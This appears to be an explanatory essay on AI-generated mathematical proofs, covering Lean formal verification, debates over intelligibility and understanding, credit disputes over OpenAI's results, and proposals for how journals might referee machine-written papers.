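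These mathematicians had a written paper to work from, and its main idea was short. OpenAI also published "reasoning walkthroughs" of the ten August results, in which the model reconstructs how it found each proof, including approaches that failed. The October papers include less material of this kind. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of those proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

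The Riemann proof is a harder test because it appeared only as code. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to hold up but thinks it will take years to distill its ideas.

It is also a difficult case for the 1979 argument, because experts accepted the theorem before anyone had simplified, generalized or even understood the proof. Volunteers did check the code in public, so DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that belief depends on what other people do, but the volunteers did not have to read the proof's argument.

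### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. Until recently a proof was usually both, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

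De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations "secures certainty", but they call it an answer rather than a solution, because a solution needs both kinds of proof. They apply the same standard to people. William Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with an inspiring but incomplete argument. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because others can't rely on the theorem and would get little credit for completing the proof.

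Both sides agree on what the Lean code establishes, so the question of whether to call the Navier–Stokes result a solution is partly about words. The two philosophers make a more substantial claim in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check every step alone and so believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

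A formal proof also meets that condition. Each step follows a simple rule, so a patient person could check it by hand, though they might learn nothing about why the theorem is true. Length is a practical obstacle, but it is for some human proofs too. No single mathematician can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, so that proof would also fail if a proof had to be intelligible to one person. If it is enough for different specialists to each understand a part, then a long AI-written proof could also become intelligible once people have worked through it.

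#### Three results from one day

Tao's ordering of three results announced on November 20, 2026, shows that proofs can be more or less intelligible. All three have formal proofs in Lean, so the ordering depends only on what people could read.

The Euler result shows that a solution can break down even if no outside force acts on the fluid. With a lot of help from AI, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a proof that other mathematicians can read.

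The paper on Alpöge and Buckmaster's similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations still needs work, but Tao could already describe the proof's strategy. The proof starts with a computed approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Specialists had thought this approach might work.

Tao could say only that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis seemed to draw on the full power of modern number theory and geometry. He noted that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about it, which they could not do if a model had worked alone.

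### Relying on proofs one has not read

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems that have passed a Lean check, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman thinks mathematicians learn by trying to doubt things. He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis: a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to imagine a third crossing will fail, and the attempt will convince them. Lean could confirm the claim, but a person who only read the result would miss this experience. Friedman also recalls that his teachers challenged his arguments even when they probably didn't doubt the conclusion, because they wanted him to be able to defend it.

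This is a good argument for studying proofs, but a weaker one against relying on Lean. By Friedman's standard, mathematicians also don't know most of the refereed theorems they cite, because they trust a referee whose name and report they never see. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat a Lean check, and several independent programs can confirm it, so readers can check this authority more easily than most.

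Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians are "routinely invoking theorems they haven't fully digested" and that expertise is selective. To him, a machine-checked theorem is just another result they can use. Nguyen's employer develops AI systems that prove theorems, but his description of how mathematicians work matches what editors and referees report.

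A theorem whose proof nobody understands is still different from one whose proof a particular user has not read. A user who has not read a proof can usually ask a specialist whether its method extends to a slightly different problem. If nobody understands the proof, there may be no one to ask, except perhaps the AI system that wrote it.

For some purposes, a correct proof is enough even if nobody understands it. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". An engineer can rely on a true inequality without knowing its proof. Mathlib's users likewise cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, without proving it again.

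### Problems as a proxy for understanding

The most prominent objection to AI companies' work in mathematics concerns understanding more than errors. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study those ideas, simplify them and eventually teach them to students. If AI companies announce solutions faster than mathematicians can do this, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much people have learned.

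More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, had not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from problems even when they fail to solve them. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. Repeating the process gives these rows:

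| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of the differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next row | 6, 6 |

He found that *n*th powers always lead to the constant *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he met them at school. If he could have asked an AI system for the answer, he might never have made the table.

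Gowers disagrees that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians see understanding as a means of solving problems, while others work on problems in order to understand. He has some sympathy with the first group and doesn't want to tell them they are wrong. For them, a correct proof that nobody understands is disappointing but still settles the question they cared about.

Levent Doğan, whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medalists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on universities and journals. Departments count papers and citations, and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

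The medalists also warn that mass-produced results "could destroy fertile ground". People may lose interest in a problem once it has an answer, even if a better proof would teach them more. DeMillo and Lipton, though hostile to AI-written proofs, give a reason to worry less. Mathematicians celebrated Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proofs. Second proofs can earn recognition, although it may be harder to persuade a student to spend years on one.

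### What referees do besides check proofs

The debate about understanding matters for journals because referees judge much more than correctness. The table compares referees' tasks with what a formal check can establish.

| What referees ask | What a formal check establishes |
|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | That it is, if the formal statement is right |
| Is the written argument right? | Nothing, unless the formal proof follows it |
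| Is the result new? | Nothing directly |
| Does the paper credit earlier work? | Nothing |
| Is the result important? | Nothing |
| Is the proof well explained? | Nothing |

A formal check can sometimes support a claim of novelty indirectly. If a public collection lists a statement as an open problem, a proof of exactly that statement is probably new, though it may still rely on an old idea.

A result's importance and the quality of its explanation also have to be judged separately from its correctness. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking. Yuen was unhappy with how the paper on quantum games presented its main idea, even though the theorem had a complete formal proof.

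#### The dispute over credit

OpenAI's ten August results all came with Lean proofs, and within days experts complained that two of the results used other people's ideas without proper credit. Howlett describes both complaints in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One OpenAI proof concerns how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, but that OpenAI presents the argument as new. He accuses the company of effectively plagiarizing his research.

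The other is about the non-sofic group. Fournier-Facio was stunned by the result until he and some colleagues read the proof as they would read a human paper. They found that its key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Howlett says Thom co-authored both, but the Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, credits one result to Kun alone and the other to Kun and Thom. Thom called OpenAI's proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

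OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later corrected the wording. Fournier-Facio thinks that the company's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper and that its publicity department was careless. In September Thom also asked whether OpenAI had used his ChatGPT conversations about unpublished work, and the company said it had not, according to 新智元's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026).

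Lean could not have prevented this dispute, because the code records which library theorems a proof uses but not where an idea came from. Specialists noticed the connections quickly because they knew the earlier papers, and a good referee might have asked for the missing citations before publication. Citations also help readers understand a proof, since the older papers may explain the idea at greater length.

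The Leiden Declaration, a statement by researchers from 15 universities, raises the same problem more generally. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, which announces the declaration, asks how anyone can tell whether an AI-written proof is new or "simply a clever reformulation of existing work". Somebody has to ask this about each of the 722 papers.

### Dividing the work

If Lean can check whether a theorem is true, referees could spend their time on the questions that Lean can't settle. The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed accepting AI-generated mathematical text as a proof only if it comes with a formal proof. Buzzard (2025) posted a slide from Riehl's talk in *Discussion*, an online thread where Riehl and others then debated the idea.

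Judging importance first could save a lot of time. Experts need at most about half an hour to give a quick opinion on a paper's importance. For OpenAI's 722 papers, that comes to 361 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, compared with three to four years for full refereeing. The nine weeks exclude the time to check formal statements, citations and explanations, but editors could skip those checks for papers that nobody finds interesting.

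#### The double standard

Timothy Chow, another participant in the thread, objected that the rule would demand a formal proof from AI but not from people. He asked why an argument's origin should matter if experts have properly checked it.

Riehl replied that she deliberately wants a higher standard for AI. A mathematician who writes a proof usually knows more than appears on the page. They can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Readers can't assume the same of model-generated text. In support, Tao pointed out that people gain insight from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and that the way they present a proof conveys some of this insight to the reader.

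Chow came to think that a double standard might be useful. Most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants but disliked AI-written proofs, so they might accept formal proof as a defense against AI-written ones. One of his two remaining practical worries was that nobody can draw a clean line between human and AI work. He had served on a prize committee that honored a paper whose proof depended on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial algebra program. To run the notebook, he had to email an author for a missing piece. Under a strict rule, it would be unclear whether that paper contained a proof.

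He also worried that people would lie. If authors who admitted to using AI had to spend months on a formal proof, many would hide it so they could publish immediately. Jason Rute, who also took part, had met a mathematician with a new PhD who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and was afraid to say so.

This objection was stronger in November 2025 than it is now. AI can write many formal proofs in days, so honesty is less of a burden, at least in fields that Mathlib covers well. In other fields, the rule could still keep out a good paper because nobody has formalized the background. If formal proofs become easy to produce in every field, journals could ask all authors for them, and the double standard would disappear.

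#### Making the reader's part smaller

Kim Morrison suggested a format that would limit what a reviewer has to read. One file would contain only the formal statement and use no definitions from outside Mathlib. A separate file would contain the main theorem. For the sum of two even numbers, the two files could look like this:

```lean
-- MainTheorem.lean
import Mathlib
def StatementOfTheorem : Prop :=
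  ∀ a b : ℕ, Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)

-- ProofOfMainTheorem.lean
import MainTheorem
theorem mainTheorem : StatementOfTheorem :=
  fun _ _ ha hb => ha.add hb
```

A reviewer would read only the first file. If a theorem needs new definitions, Morrison would expect a person to submit them to Mathlib first.

Tao proposed that when a paper is too hard to formalize completely, its author could formalize only the most intricate part and assume some preparatory lemmas, which referees would check in the usual way. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof later did something similar by relying on three published results.

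None of these formats would stop people from submitting valid papers that nobody wants. Eric Vergo, a former engineer who calls himself "barely a mathematician", spent about 100 hours having Claude write more than 3,000 lines of Lean and a research paper. Everything compiled, but he could not tell whether the formal theorem matched what he intended, and the other files had broken links and improper citations. He asked whether the Lean community could handle ten such submissions a day, or a thousand.

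DeMillo and Lipton would make the authors do more of this work. They challenge AI companies to pick one result and submit a summary to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable submissions. A representative would then have to explain the result and answer the audience's questions, with the company's reputation at stake. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands a proof but a poor test of its correctness, since Alpöge, who has not mastered large parts of his own argument, might struggle with some questions about a theorem that is certainly true.

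Someone also has to write the explanations, but the first person to prove a theorem traditionally gets most of the credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving similar academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", usually meaning one that shows how a person could have thought of each step. Under such a system, a mathematician could build a career on making the Riemann proof understandable, even though Claude and Alpöge had already proved the theorem.
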